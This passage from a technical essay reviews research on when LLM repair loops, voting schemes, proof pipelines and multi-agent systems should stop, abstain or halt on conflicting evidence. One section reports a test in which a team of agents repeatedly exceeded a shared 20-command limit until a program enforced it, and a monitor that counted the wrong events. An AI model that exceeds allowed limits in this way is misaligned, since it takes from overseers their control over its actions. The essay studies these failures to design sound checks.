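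The altered prompt also makes repair look much more harmful than it usually is. In those tests, the repairing model received a copy of the problem with changed numbers or conditions, and it made 79% to 94% of the correct answers it received wrong. With the ordinary prompt, it made only 2% wrong, and five repairs raised accuracy by 13.5 points. VRR-Stop lost three of those points by stopping too soon. Repair made answers steadily worse in six of the paper's eight settings, but at least four of those six used the altered prompt.

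All the models in these tests are small and several generations old, so their rates are a poor guide to a current model's. A developer has to measure *α* and *β* for the actual repairer, because changing the prompt alone can move the boundary a long way. For Qwen2.5-3B, the boundary was 0.95 with the ordinary prompt and 0.29 with the altered one. An output with a 60% chance of being sound therefore needs another repair under the ordinary prompt but should be left alone under the altered one.

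A bad repairer can lower accuracy even with a better check. When Wu and colleagues used a specialized mathematics checker with a *J* of about 0.81, five forced repairs reduced accuracy from 72.7% to 9.7%. Even a version of the rule given the true rates ended at 66.3%, below the accuracy without repair.

The rates can also change during a run. With the ordinary prompt, the share of wrong answers that a repair fixed fell from 41.5% in the first round to 3.2% in the fifth, probably because the easy errors were fixed first. A rule that uses the first-round rate throughout will overestimate how often later repairs succeed. In another test, the first drafts had a tight length limit, and two repairs raised accuracy from 45% to 87%. The researchers then began altering the prompt, and by the sixth round accuracy had fallen to 12%. VRR-Stop achieved only 69.3% in this test because its first-round estimates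 could not predict the change. Generating a new answer each round instead of rewriting the old one kept accuracy between 47% and 85%.

### When the check carries almost no information

In the Llama test, the check flagged 61% of correct answers and 64% of wrong ones, so a flag was almost no evidence that an answer was wrong. VRR-Stop cut accuracy from 80.3% to 22.3%.

The cause was the way the system estimated the check's error rates. Without using labels, it tried to separate the answers into a group that usually passed and a group that usually didn't, based on how many of the repeated votes passed each answer. With a *J* near zero, the two groups look alike. The true false-rejection rate was 61%, but the system estimated 27% with 120 answers and 7.7% with 300, so more data made the estimate worse. Because the estimate was so low, the system treated every flag as strong evidence of an error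 and kept sending correct answers to a repairer that spoiled 94% of them.

A low *J* doesn't always lead to this. On a tool-use benchmark where *J* was 0.07, VRR-Stop finished only three points below no repair. An error in the estimates matters only if it moves the belief across the boundary. In simulations, the rule chose the wrong action 18.3% of the time when *J* was at most 0.15 and the gain was close to zero, but only 1.4% when *J* was above 0.4 or the gain was far from zero.

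For checks this weak, Wu and colleagues propose VRR-Guard, which doesn't estimate any rates. It keeps the first output and replaces it only if a later version gets at least five more passes out of eight, so it never replaces an output that gets four or more. On the Llama test, this brought accuracy back to 79.3%. With the ordinary prompt, where repair worked well, accuracy was 6.5 points lower with VRR-Guard than with five forced repairs. The researchers chose the margin of five by replaying these same tests, so it may work less well elsewhere.

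Developers should use labelled outputs to decide whether to switch to the fallback, VRR-Guard. If the check passes correct and wrong outputs at about the same rate, they should switch to it or, preferably, replace the check. Labels are also necessary when the check is ordinary code, because running it eight times gives the same result each time.

### The third branch

VRR-Stop has only two actions, repair and return. If the budget runs out, it returns the current output, even when *b* is 0.03 and the output is almost certainly wrong. VRR-Guard has the same problem, except that it returns the version it kept.

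The gap also appears before the budget runs out, because the boundary shows only whether a repair would help and doesn't test whether the output is good enough to use. With the altered prompt and Qwen2.5-3B, the rule would return an output with an estimated 70% chance of being wrong, because a repair would make things worse on average.

In the extreme case, no rewriting can resolve the contradiction. If the company's own files disagree about its revenue, rereading them won't show which figure is right, so *α* is close to zero. The boundary is then also close to zero, and VRR-Stop returns a figure at once. Repair should stop at that point, but the figure should not be treated as finished. A developer should estimate *α* separately for each kind of contradiction, since a miscopied number may be much easier to repair than a conflict between files.

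The system should decide separately when to stop repairing and what to do with the output. Once the gain is no longer positive, or the budget has run out, it should compute *q* = 1 − *b* and apply the thresholds from the previous section. In that section's example, it returns the output if *q* is below 0.07, adds a caveat if *q* is between 0.07 and 0.5, and halts and abstains if *q* is higher. With no repairs left, it would return the output with three passes out of four, add a caveat with two, and abstain with one. If the output triggers an irreversible payment, a caveat is no use, so the system should also halt with two passes.

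The same costs can show whether another round is worth its price. Suppose that the system may make one more repair, collect four new votes and then choose the cheapest response:

| Belief now | Cheapest response now | Expected loss now | Expected loss after one more round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Halt and abstain | 20 | 14.8 |
| 0.56 | Add a caveat | 18.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.98 | Return | 2.1 | 5.4 |

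At a belief of 0.03, another round is worth it only if the repair and the votes together cost less than 5.2. Otherwise the system should abstain now, even though VRR-Stop's estimate of the gain from repairing would be large.

In the middle row, the repair adds almost nothing, because four more votes on the unrepaired output would reduce the expected loss to 10.4. Nearly all the benefit comes from better evidence about whether to trust the output, which VRR-Stop's gain formula leaves out. This assumes the new votes are independent of the first four, which is more likely if they come from a different kind of check.

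### Voting until one answer leads by *k*

Instead of repairing an answer, a system can generate several new ones and pick the most common. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that does this at every step of a long task. It generates answers until one has come up *k* more times than any other, then moves to the next step.

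Suppose a step has two possible answers and each draw is right with probability *p*, independently of the rest. The first answer to lead by *k* is the right one with probability

*pᵏ* / (*pᵏ* + (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*)

With 90% accuracy, each vote for an answer multiplies the odds in its favour by 9, so a lead of three gives odds of 729 to 1. That sounds safe, but over 1,000 steps it isn't:

| Lead required | Average votes per step | Chance that one step is right | Chance that 1,000 steps are all right |
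|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7 | 99.86% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 99.98% | 0.86 |
| 5 | 6.2 | 99.998% | 0.98 |

Raising the required lead *k* from 3 to 5 adds about two and a half calls per step and makes a run that would probably fail almost certain to succeed. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a 90% chance of finishing without an error, a lead of five is enough for 1,000 steps and a lead of eight is enough for a million.

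Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to return one move and the resulting position. The system made every move correctly using GPT-4.1 mini and a lead of three. That lead was enough because the model's error rate was around one in a thousand.

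MAKER also discards an answer before counting it if it is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. The error rate rose to about 10% once answers passed roughly 700 tokens. More importantly, discarding badly formatted answers reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. A system that repairs malformed answers instead of discarding them may be counting its least reliable votes.

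The voting procedure has no limit and no way to abstain. One step took 18 rounds, which would practically never happen at the usual error rate, even in a million steps, so that step must have been unusually hard for the model. A developer can treat a long vote as a warning sign. With 90% accuracy and a required lead of three votes, fewer than 1% of 1,000-step runs would include a step that needs more than 19 votes. A run that has no winner after 19 votes on a step should halt or try another method, because the assumption behind the voting has probably failed.

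### Steps on which voting makes things worse

Requiring a larger voting lead makes the system less accurate when the model is more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one. If a model is right only 40% of the time on some step and always makes the same error, voting until one answer leads by three votes selects the right answer 23% of the time. Requiring a lead of five lowers that to 12%.

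In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) studied Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. The models' error rate was near zero on most moves but above 50% on a few "hard steps". Each call saw only the current position, so once the system accepted a wrong move, no later call could undo it.

With voting that required a lead of three, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle in every run with 14 pieces on each side, in none with 15, and in 96% with 16. One consistently wrong move was enough to make every run with 15 fail. If the failures came from errors accumulating with length, the success rate would not have recovered at 16.

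Pushkin and Abbé's LEAD system first draws several independent predictions of the next move and accepts the move if they all match. If they don't, it has the model play eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before, and discards any continuation that contradicts moves already made. It counts the remaining continuations as votes for the next move until one option leads by three. Looking ahead helps because a wrong move may lead to a position that makes no sense, and the model can correct itself before it answers.

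With LEAD, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 15 pieces a side. The success rate of o4-mini, a smaller model, rose from 16% to 56% with 12 pieces a side and from zero to 76% with 13. But LEAD can't detect a mistake that appears in every prediction. If a model gives the same wrong move 95% of the time, 12 predictions will all agree on that move more than half the time, and the system will accept it without looking ahead.

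The two studies agree that voting works when a model doesn't keep failing on the same steps. On the Towers of Hanoi, Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 sampled moves and found no move that it got wrong both times. Before relying on votes, a developer can run the model repeatedly on a labelled set of steps and count how often the same step fails again. If failures recur, the system needs different evidence or a different model. In Pushkin and Abbé's tests, the hard steps differed from model to model.

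A contradiction between two workers is therefore a good reason to investigate, and to keep investigating even if a majority agrees on one answer. Three more workers who read the same ambiguous table may all make the same mistake.

### Stopping a search when the evidence is complete

A system that searches for missing evidence needs a different stopping rule, because it has no finished output to vote on. *HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) proposes one for questions that require several facts from different documents. The rule ends only the search, and the agent then answers the question.

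Before the search, a model lists the claims an answer would need. To find where the director of a certain film was born, for example, the agent needs to know who directed it and where that person was born. After each search, a small trained model compares every claim with the new sentences and labels it as matched, partly matched or unmatched. HALT ends the search only when every claim is labeled as matched, however confident the agent is.

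Roh and Han tested this on three sets of questions, with agents built on models of 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller agent usually used all eight of its allowed searches. With claims generated from the question alone, HALT reduced the number of searches by 17%, 18% and 2%, while accuracy stayed within the researchers' two-point margin. The larger agent instead stopped before HALT had found a match for every claim on 51% to 79% of questions. Making it continue on those questions raised accuracy across all questions by 7.1, 2.8 and 3.6 points.

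These tests used a small collection of paragraphs that was sure to contain the evidence. When the agent had to search all of Wikipedia, HALT matched every claim on only 6.4% of questions in one set, even with claims taken from the benchmark's own annotations. The agent got 39% of those right, compared with 11% overall. On the rest, it used up its searches and answered anyway. Roh and Han describe HALT as abstaining on these questions, but it abstained only from ending the search early. This rule, too, needs a third branch. When the search budget runs out with a claim unmatched, the system could name that claim and decline to answer.

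HALT also needs changes before it can handle contradictions. It keeps the best label found so far for each claim, and none of its three labels means "contradicted". If the first file gives revenue of $48 million, the revenue claim has a match, and a second file that gives $41 million can't remove it. HALT would need a fourth label for contradictions and a list of what would settle the conflict, such as the audited accounts and the dates of the financial year. The search could then end once it found everything on the list, and the run could halt if it didn't.

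### How mathematical proof pipelines accept, reject and give up

Systems that write mathematical proofs have some of the most explicit stopping rules, because a single serious gap invalidates a proof. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a system that solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A model writes a proof and tries to improve it. A checker then lists critical errors and gaps in the justification, an optional step removes false alarms from the list, and the model revises the proof. The pipeline accepts a proof only if it passes five checks, and rejects it if serious problems persist.

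*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reused the pipeline on another set of problems and gives its exact limits. Any failed check sends the proof back for revision and resets the count of passed checks. A run ends without a solution after ten failed checks in a row, and it can go through at most 30 rounds of checking and fixing. The system makes up to 100 parallel runs until at least one returns a proof, but none did on two of the problems.

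Requiring five passes in a row is strict. If the check passed 20% of flawed proofs and its results were independent, a flawed proof would get through about once in 3,100 tries. If the check flagged 10% of sound proofs, the requirement would send 41% of them back for unnecessary revision. Huang and Yang report from experience that their checker seldom misses critical errors, but they didn't measure its error rates. Running the pipeline many times in parallel also raises the chance that a flawed proof gets through. If each run had a 1% chance of returning a flawed proof for a problem the model can't solve, 100 runs would return at least one 63% of the time.

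*An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) shows how such a rule can look safer than it is. Its pipeline accepts a rewritten mathematics problem after five judges approve it twice in a row, and the paper puts the chance of accepting a flawed one below one in ten billion. The calculation assumes that the judges err independently and that each passes 4% of flawed problems. But the 4% comes from an audit of 25 problems that the judges had rejected, one of them by mistake. Because the audit covered only rejected problems, it can't show how often the judges accept flawed ones.

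Voting is also the wrong way to combine detailed reviews of a proof. In *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), several reviewers read the whole argument, and one concrete fatal defect is enough to reject it, however many approve. The pipeline then revises the proof or explores a new approach. *QED* (2026) first compares the statement the proof establishes with the original problem, word by word, and does other basic checks before the expensive line-by-line review. After a failure, a separate agent decides whether to revise the proof, revise the plan or start again with a new plan. That choice affects *α*, because polishing the wording of a proof won't help if its plan is wrong.

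Google DeepMind's Aletheia can explicitly give up on a problem. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which three agents write, check and revise a proof until the checker approves it or the attempts reach a preset limit. On PhD-level exercises, Aletheia returned solutions to fewer than 60% of the problems, and more than 82% of those solutions were correct. The researchers consider the ability to give up useful because experts have little time to read wrong proofs.

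Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that two versions of Aletheia each returned solutions to the same six of FirstProof's ten research-level problems and abstained on the other four. Most of the experts consulted considered nine of the 12 solutions correct, though they disagreed about one of the nine. Abstaining did not filter out every error, since each version returned at least one solution that passed all its checks but that the experts rejected.

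A final filter labelled each proof correct, fixable or wrong. It discarded one as wrong and marked two as fixable, and the system revised both without human help. Experts accepted one and found a critical flaw in the other. Two cases can't establish a rate, but the second illustrates why a revised proof needs a full new check, not just confirmation that the listed faults are gone.

An empty result isn't always a decision to abstain. Some of Aletheia's missing solutions came with an explicit statement that it had found none, while others simply ran out of time. *ProofCouncil* (2026), another system that took part in a FirstProof challenge, submitted nothing for one problem because of repeated timeouts from the service that ran its model. Someone who sees only a missing proof can't tell whether the system tried and failed or never got an answer from the model. (Of its nine submissions, referees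 accepted six with at most minor revisions, asked for major revisions to one and rejected two.)

In all these systems, a language model judges the proof. *Turing Agent* (2026) distinguishes this from formal checking, in which a program such as Lean verifies every step. Formal checking makes it easy to decide when to accept a proof, but a system still needs a rule for what to do when no proof passes. *MathForm* (2026), which translates mathematical statements into Lean, allows three rounds. It stops at the first version that Lean can process and that a model judges faithful to the original, and it discards any statement that never passes both tests.

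*VeriLogic* (2026) tries to prove or disprove a conclusion in Lean, with up to three repairs. If every attempt fails, it still gives an answer based on its informal reasoning. Its documentation lists answer correctness and proof verification as separate measures. A pipeline that uses such a system should pass on both the answer and whether it was proved, or the next agent may treat an unproved answer as proved.

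A fixed limit on attempts doesn't account for whether they are making progress. *EULER* (2026) pauses a line of work after two consecutive stages that produce nothing new and checkable, such as a counterexample, a reusable lemma or a more precise description of the obstacle. The same rule would suit the revenue report. If two rereadings of the files turn up no new page, date or definition, a third is unlikely to resolve the contradiction, even if there is plenty of budget left.

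## How a coordinated system differs from one agent that finds the same conflict

If a single agent reads both of the company's files, its context contains the $41 million, the $48 million and anything it has written about the difference. It can reopen either file and mention the conflict in its answer without relying on another agent to pass anything on. If two workers each read one file, each report has to include its figure with enough detail to show that both figures describe the same quantity. The lead then has to notice that they differ, and every later handoff has to include the lead's warning until it reaches an agent, a program or a person able to stop the run.

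Each condition lowers the chance that the analyst learns of the conflict. Suppose the workers report both figures 70% of the time, the lead notices 70% of the conflicts it receives, and 70% of its flags reach the final output. The system then reports 34% of the conflicts its workers have read about. A single agent doesn't depend on workers' reports, so at the same rates it would report 49%. But several workers can read more files than one agent, which makes them more likely to find both figures. Only an experiment can show which effect is larger.

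### A claim the lead never receives

Better reasoning can't make up for a figure that the lead never received. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) proves more generally that an agent can always choose a valid action only if all the situations that look the same to it share at least one valid action.

Suppose that one worker reports revenue of $48 million and the other leaves the conflicting figure in its file out of its summary. The lead's context may then be the same as if the second file had no revenue figure. The lead should halt in the first case and return the report in the second, but no prompt can make it do both if the contexts are identical. It could halt in both cases, but that would stop every run in which only one file gives the revenue.

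Heng tested the idea with 40 logs of changes that three teams had made to a shared setting. The agent had to name the current version. GPT-6 Sol solved all 40 tasks when it could see the last event. With that event hidden, three answers were equally possible, and the model solved 12 to 17 tasks. Neither more reasoning, nor a planner and verifier, nor a five-way vote raised the score significantly above chance. Adding one sentence that stated the current version brought the score back to 40. In a repeat with Claude Haiku 5.5, 76 of 80 answers named the version that would be current if the hidden event had changed nothing.

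These tasks were impossible by design, so the low scores mostly confirm the proof. Haiku's answers are more informative because they suggest that a lead given only one revenue figure will probably assume there is no other. GPT-6 Sol's stated confidence fell from 1.0 to between 0.35 and 0.45 when the event was hidden, so it apparently detected that something was missing. But a worker's summary usually gives no sign that another figure has been left out.

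### 73 planted conflicts under three delegation policies

*Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traced where conflicts disappear between the source documents and the final report. The researchers used 11 tasks from a benchmark of legal work, in which agents review documents before a business deal and write a report on the deal's red flags. To plant a conflict, they changed a recurring number in some folders but not in others. They planted 73 conflicts, five to seven per task, and gave the agents only the ordinary instructions.

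The experiment compared a single agent with two ways of delegating. Under optional delegation, the lead agent could read documents itself, create workers, or do both. Under mandatory delegation, each worker read an assigned part of the collection, and the lead could not open the documents. GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 each ran every task twice under each policy, with about the same spending, giving 438 observations per policy. Another model judged whether each report explicitly flagged the discrepancy and compared the two numbers accurately.

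| Policy | Both claims retrieved | Both claims reached the lead | Both claims in the report | Conflict detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 50.2% | 50.2% | 18.3% | 16.2% |
| Optional delegation | 62.8% | 54.8% | 25.8% | 24.2% |
| Mandatory delegation | 68.7% | 24.4% | 15.8% | 13.2% |

Mandatory delegation found the most evidence but detected the fewest conflicts. Most of the loss occurred when the workers reported to the lead. The workers had retrieved both claims in 301 cases, but their reports contained both in only 106 (35.2%) of them. This is understandable, because a revenue figure looks unremarkable to a worker that hasn't seen the conflicting figure.

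The single agent had no such handoff and still flagged at most a third of the conflicts for which it had read both claims (71 of 220). An agent with both claims in its context may not compare them, especially when nobody has asked it to look for contradictions.

The overall figures also hide differences between the models:

| Model | Single agent | Optional delegation | Mandatory delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
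| GPT-5.6 Luna | 15.8% | 23.3% | 10.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 17.1% | 19.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15.8% | 30.1% | 17.8% |

Mandatory delegation lowered detection for the two GPT models but raised it slightly for Haiku. Haiku also accounts for 60% of the additional conflicts detected under optional delegation. Working alone, it retrieved both claims in only 21.2% of cases, so it had the most to gain from workers that read more. The GPT leads mostly did their own reading when delegation was optional. They created workers in fewer than half of those runs, and the workers' reports contained both claims in just one of 146 cases for each model.

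### One worker with both claims, or two workers with one each

Zhang and colleagues then took the cases in which mandatory delegation had retrieved both claims and grouped them by which agents had read the claims. They compared detection with the single agent's results on the same cases.

| Who read the claims under mandatory delegation | Cases | Detected under mandatory delegation | Detected by the single agent |
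|---|---|---|---|
| One worker read both | 111 | 34.2% | 22.5% |
| Different workers read them | 190 | 10.0% | 18.9% |

A worker with a smaller set of documents was better than the single agent at finding conflicts within that set. When the two conflicting claims were split between workers, the system detected about half as many conflicts as the single agent. Workers left out at least one of the claims in 73.2% of these cases, compared with 50.5% when one worker had read both.

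Even when the lead received both claims, the final report often left out the conflict. It flagged 72.2% of conflicts when one worker supplied both claims, but only 17.1% when the claims came from different workers. Part of this gap probably exists because a worker that has already noticed a conflict has a reason to report both claims and explain why. The lead then only has to repeat the finding, whereas with separate reports it has to compare the claims itself.

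If all 301 pairs had made it through the first handoff to the lead, and the lead had flagged them at the single agent's rate of about a third, mandatory delegation would have detected an estimated 22% of the conflicts instead of 13.2%. The 22% figure is close to the result for optional delegation.

The study has several limits. The difference between mandatory delegation and the single agent is 13 cases out of 438, and the cases are not independent, because they come from repeated runs of only 11 tasks. Zhang and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and all the conflicts are numerical. Mandatory delegation combined workers, divided documents and a lead that couldn't read the sources, so the experiment can't show which of these made the results worse. The researchers also decided after the fact which versions of GPT-5.6's mandatory-delegation reports to grade. A manual inspection found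 three cases in which the judge had credited a report for a neighbouring comparison.

The comparison between one worker and several is also observational. Contradictions between claims in different parts of a collection may be harder for any agent to detect, and the single agent did detect slightly fewer of them. A better test would give agents identical evidence and vary only which agent receives which claim. Even so, the results are a good reason to let the workers' reading overlap and to let the lead open the sources. If a halting rule relies on the lead to notice contradictions, it won't stop the pipeline when the lead misses one.

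### Conflicts that no pair of agents can see

Comparing the workers' outputs two at a time would catch the conflicting revenue figures, but not a contradiction that appears only when three outputs are combined, like the earlier one between sales, costs and profit. Heng studied such conflicts in a task where agents match terms from different ontologies, which are structured vocabularies for a subject. Suppose one agent matches "Author" in vocabulary A to "Writer" in B, another matches "Writer" in B to "Contributor" in C, and a third matches "Contributor" in C to "Author of paper" in A. Each match looks reasonable, but together they imply that "Author" and "Author of paper", two different terms in A, mean the same thing.

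Heng built 40 tasks around conflicts of this kind, using real vocabularies. In one arrangement, a single agent saw all the candidate matches and knew the rules. In the others, a separate agent handled each pair of vocabularies and the system merged the results.

| Arrangement | Tasks with a hidden conflict left | Quality of the matches (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with the full view | 0 of 40 | 0.803 |
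| Split views, no check | 9 of 40 | 0.796 |
| Split views, check on each pair | 9 of 40 | 0.796 |
| Split views, check on the whole network | 0 of 40 | 0.774 |

(F1 combines the share of correct matches that the system kept with the share of kept matches that are correct.)

The pairwise check flagged nothing, because no pair contained an error it could detect. The network-wide check found all nine conflicts and raised no false alarms on 20 tasks without a conflict. But the system then sent each conflict to every agent whose match was part of the chain, and each agent deleted its own match. This removed 47 matches, when one well-chosen deletion per conflict would have been enough. No agent could see the whole chain and decide which match was wrong. Pausing to let one agent or a person choose which match to delete might have preserved more good matches.

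The experiment used one model, and the 95% interval for the rate of 9 in 40 is 12% to 38%. Heng also found conflicts like these outside the laboratory, in 23 of 45 sets of matches that automated systems produced for a public competition between 2018 and 2024.

The full-view agent did much better here than Zhang and colleagues' single agent, probably because it had a small, defined task and a specific rule to check. An agent that has to find two numbers in a large collection of documents may not do as well.

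Heng also shows that pairwise checks are enough if the overlaps between agents' information contain no loops, as when a lead holds every shared fact and compares each worker with that record. This works only if the lead holds the facts themselves, because a lead that receives only summaries is another agent with a partial view.

### Who can stop the run

A worker that finds conflicting figures can report the conflict, but it usually can't stop the other workers or prevent the writer from starting. In most pipelines, only the lead or the surrounding program has the authority to halt, meaning that its decision prevents the later steps from running.

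Heng tested the difference between information and authority by giving a planner, an executor and a verifier a shared limit of 20 commands. The team exceeded the limit in all five ordinary runs, using 57 to 72 commands. When the agents could see the live count, the median fell from 70 to 29, but four of the five runs still went over. When the program refused the 21st command, every run stopped at exactly 20, and the average score for partial progress was about the same as before (0.874, compared with 0.860). Giving the executor 14 commands and the verifier six also kept the team within the limit.

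The experiment had only five runs in each arrangement, all with one model on one task. Unlike a command count, which is exact, a contradiction flag may be a false alarm. But the experiment supports putting the final decision in code. The program could keep a list of unresolved conflicts and block any step that depends on one until an authorized agent or person has closed it. The lead would still judge whether two claims conflict, but the block would hold even if the lead forgot the conflict.

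The program has to monitor the right thing. In an earlier version of Heng's test, it counted entries in an internal ledger, but the limit applied to shell commands. Teams issued 22 to 67 commands, and the program made no difference. Similarly, a program that searches the lead's final summary for the word "conflict" will miss any conflict the lead left out, so it has to receive the flag directly from the check.

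*CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between agents that operate computers, shows that an agent can identify a conflict correctly and still leave the system in the wrong state, which is another reason not to entrust the whole response to a model. When a subagent's text contradicted the screen, weaker models followed the text, while stronger ones inspected the screen and cited the evidence. But the stronger models were much less reliable at closing actions. Even GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 failed more than 58% of them, often because they didn't release a shared lock or hand a task to another agent.

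### What the factor of 17.2 measures

People often cite *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that errors multiply in multi-agent systems. The paper compared a single agent with four ways of organizing several agents, across six benchmarks and 260 configurations. It reported that errors were amplified 17.2 times when the agents worked independently, 7.8 times when peers debated, 5.1 times when a lead was combined with peer messages, and 4.4 times when a central lead coordinated the agents. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now out of date.

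The factor of 17.2 is a "trace-level" measure, estimated from the tokens in the run logs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. It can't mean 17 times as many wrong answers, because the single agent already failed 53.4% of its tasks. The independent agents failed 63.0%, only 1.18 times as many. Agents with a central lead failed 53.7%, almost the same as the single agent.

The study found that the rate of factual errors rose by 4.6% when agents worked independently. This is a relative increase, so a rate of 20% would become about 20.9%. A final step joins the independent agents' outputs without comparing them, so each agent's errors remain, but joining the outputs adds few new ones. The other arrangements, in which agents check one another's work or a lead checks it, reduced factual errors by 22.7% on average.

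The two numbers measure different things, and neither is the probability that a flagged output is wrong. A developer who used the factor of 17.2 to set a halting threshold would stop far too many runs. When Kim and colleagues controlled for each system's other features, the trace-level factor had no significant effect on performance. There is better evidence that a step comparing the agents' outputs helps.

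Kim and colleagues also found that a central lead reduced omissions of relevant context to 8.3%, from 15.8–25.2% for single agents. They counted failures to use information that the run had already established and that the current step needed. The large losses that Zhang and colleagues measured at the handoff in document reviews were different, because they involved numbers that the worker had read but had not identified as important. A lead may therefore keep track of known facts well but still fail to recover a fact that no worker reported.

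### Narrow roles and the final step

Dividing a task more finely can make each part easier but the results harder to reconcile. Santos (2026) tested this in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, using 40 invented cases of value-added tax on sales between countries. Each case required five decisions. The last depended on all the others and was whether the customer, rather than the supplier, must account for the tax. Santos kept the model, tools and subtasks the same, changed only how many workers shared the subtasks, and ran every case five times under each arrangement.

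| Arrangement | Accuracy | Wrong runs | Wrong runs that first failed at the final step | Accuracy with a planted wrong record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, no coordinating program | 75.5% | 49 | 19 | 56.0% |
| One worker | 72.0% | 56 | 33 | 40.5% |
| Two workers | 83.0% | 34 | 19 | 34.5% |
| Three workers | 83.0% | 34 | 17 | 34.5% |
| Five workers | 77.0% | 46 | 39 | 31.0% |

With the narrowest roles, 39 of 46 wrong runs first went wrong at the final step, where one worker had to combine four records it had not produced. The single agent more often went wrong earlier, when deciding which country's rules applied. Narrow roles largely removed that mistake, but there were more mistakes at the final step.

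Santos calls this study a pilot. It used one model from a cheaper tier, and none of its planned accuracy comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The pattern is still relevant to halting because the last worker is often the only one that sees all the records. If the developer expects that worker to detect a contradiction, it needs at least access to the evidence behind the records.

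The last column shows what happened when Santos replaced one record with a wrong one that had the right format and cited a plausible rule. The coordinated systems lost 31.5 to 48.5 percentage points of accuracy, while the single agent lost 19.5. Once a record had passed the format checks, later workers treated it as established. The coordinated systems replaced the planted record more often than the single agent did (about 78% of cases versus 58%) but still ended with lower accuracy. Sometimes the replacement was also wrong, and sometimes other workers had already used the bad record.

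The comparison with the single agent is somewhat unfair. Santos changed the single agent's record after the agent had written all five decisions, so the other four could not have been based on the error. This problem doesn't affect comparisons among the coordinated systems, where the version with one worker lost less accuracy than those with several. After a flag, the pipeline has to correct the disputed record and rerun the steps that used it.

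### The dispute over shared context

In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Walden Yan (2025) of Cognition, a company that builds coding agents, made an early case against dividing work this way. Yan argued that agents should share context because "actions carry implicit decisions". Two agents that write parts of the same program may each make a reasonable choice about style or unusual inputs, and those choices may conflict even if neither agent states them. A check that compares only the agents' explicit claims will miss the conflict.

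Yan has since narrowed the objection. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) reports that Cognition now uses systems in which several agents contribute to a task but the writing stays "single-threaded". Yan still sees little practical use for groups of agents that write in parallel. Single-threaded writing fits the evidence on conflicts quite well, since one writer has a chance to see incompatible suggestions before they become part of the product.

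*An Agentic Multi-Agent Architecture for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2026) offers some support for sharing context. It describes a single model writing reports in which page eight contradicted page three. Splitting the work among six agents helped, but letting them all read and change one shared record helped more. The developers noticed this while building the system and did not run a controlled comparison.

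The strongest evidence for using many agents comes from a test of finding contradictions. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 16 collections of software documentation, each with 20 planted contradictions. The agents had no lead and no assigned parts. Each could publish findings to a shared store, cite earlier findings, and search the store. A search returned a limited number of messages, ranked partly by how often other agents had cited them. With Claude Sonnet 5, one agent found 10.6% of the contradictions and eight agents found 57.5%.

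With the smaller Qwen3.5-9B model, the system with the searchable store found 29.4% of the contradictions with 16 agents and 50.9% with 128. Two systems that instead put all the agents' output into every agent's context never found more than 7%, however many agents they had. So "share context" is good advice only if agents can find the relevant part of what the others have shared.

These results don't directly contradict those of Zhang and colleagues. Qi and colleagues told their agents to look for contradictions, and any agent could follow a message back to its source. In the document reviews, the agents were writing a general report, and under mandatory delegation the lead couldn't return to the documents. Qi and colleagues also scored generously. They did not penalize false reports, and they counted a contradiction as found if a reported pair included the altered passage, even if the other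 passage was wrong. The 57.5% therefore measures how much the group could find, but not how often a pipeline that halted on its reports would stop for no reason. The store also helped only slightly in small groups. Four of the smaller agents found 10.0% with it, compared with 8.1% for agents that didn't communicate.

Delegation also has mixed effects on other kinds of information. In *FlyAOC* (2026), agents extracted facts about fruit-fly genes from research papers. On two types of annotation, a multi-agent system beat a single agent about twice as often as it lost. The single agent did better on 20% of one type and 26% of the other, possibly because the worker agents' summaries dropped details.

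### Should the same conflict stop a coordinated system sooner?

One argument for stopping sooner is that readers may assume the system has already reconciled its sources. A finished report from a lead agent with several workers looks as if the sources were compared, even if no agent compared them. None of these experiments tested human readers, but Santos's later workers made a similar mistake when they relied on records that had passed only a format check. A single agent's answer can mislead readers too, though it may look less like something others have reviewed.

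The flag may also be the only remaining record of the conflict. If a single agent notices two revenue figures and continues, both usually remain in its context for a while, and it may return to them. In a coordinated system, the next agent may receive only the figure that the lead chose, so without the flag it has no information about the conflict.

In the earlier example, if a flagged output has a 30% chance of being wrong, the expected loss is 14 for returning it with a caveat, 20 for stopping and 30 for returning it without a caveat. A single agent that writes its own caveat should therefore continue. In a coordinated system, the caveat may be lost before the output reaches the reader, which has the same effect as never adding it. Continuing with a caveat is then better than stopping only if the caveat reaches the reader more than 62.5% of the time. If each handoff preserves the caveat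 85% of the time, it reaches the reader 72% of the time after two handoffs, so the pipeline should continue, but only 61% of the time after three, so it should stop.

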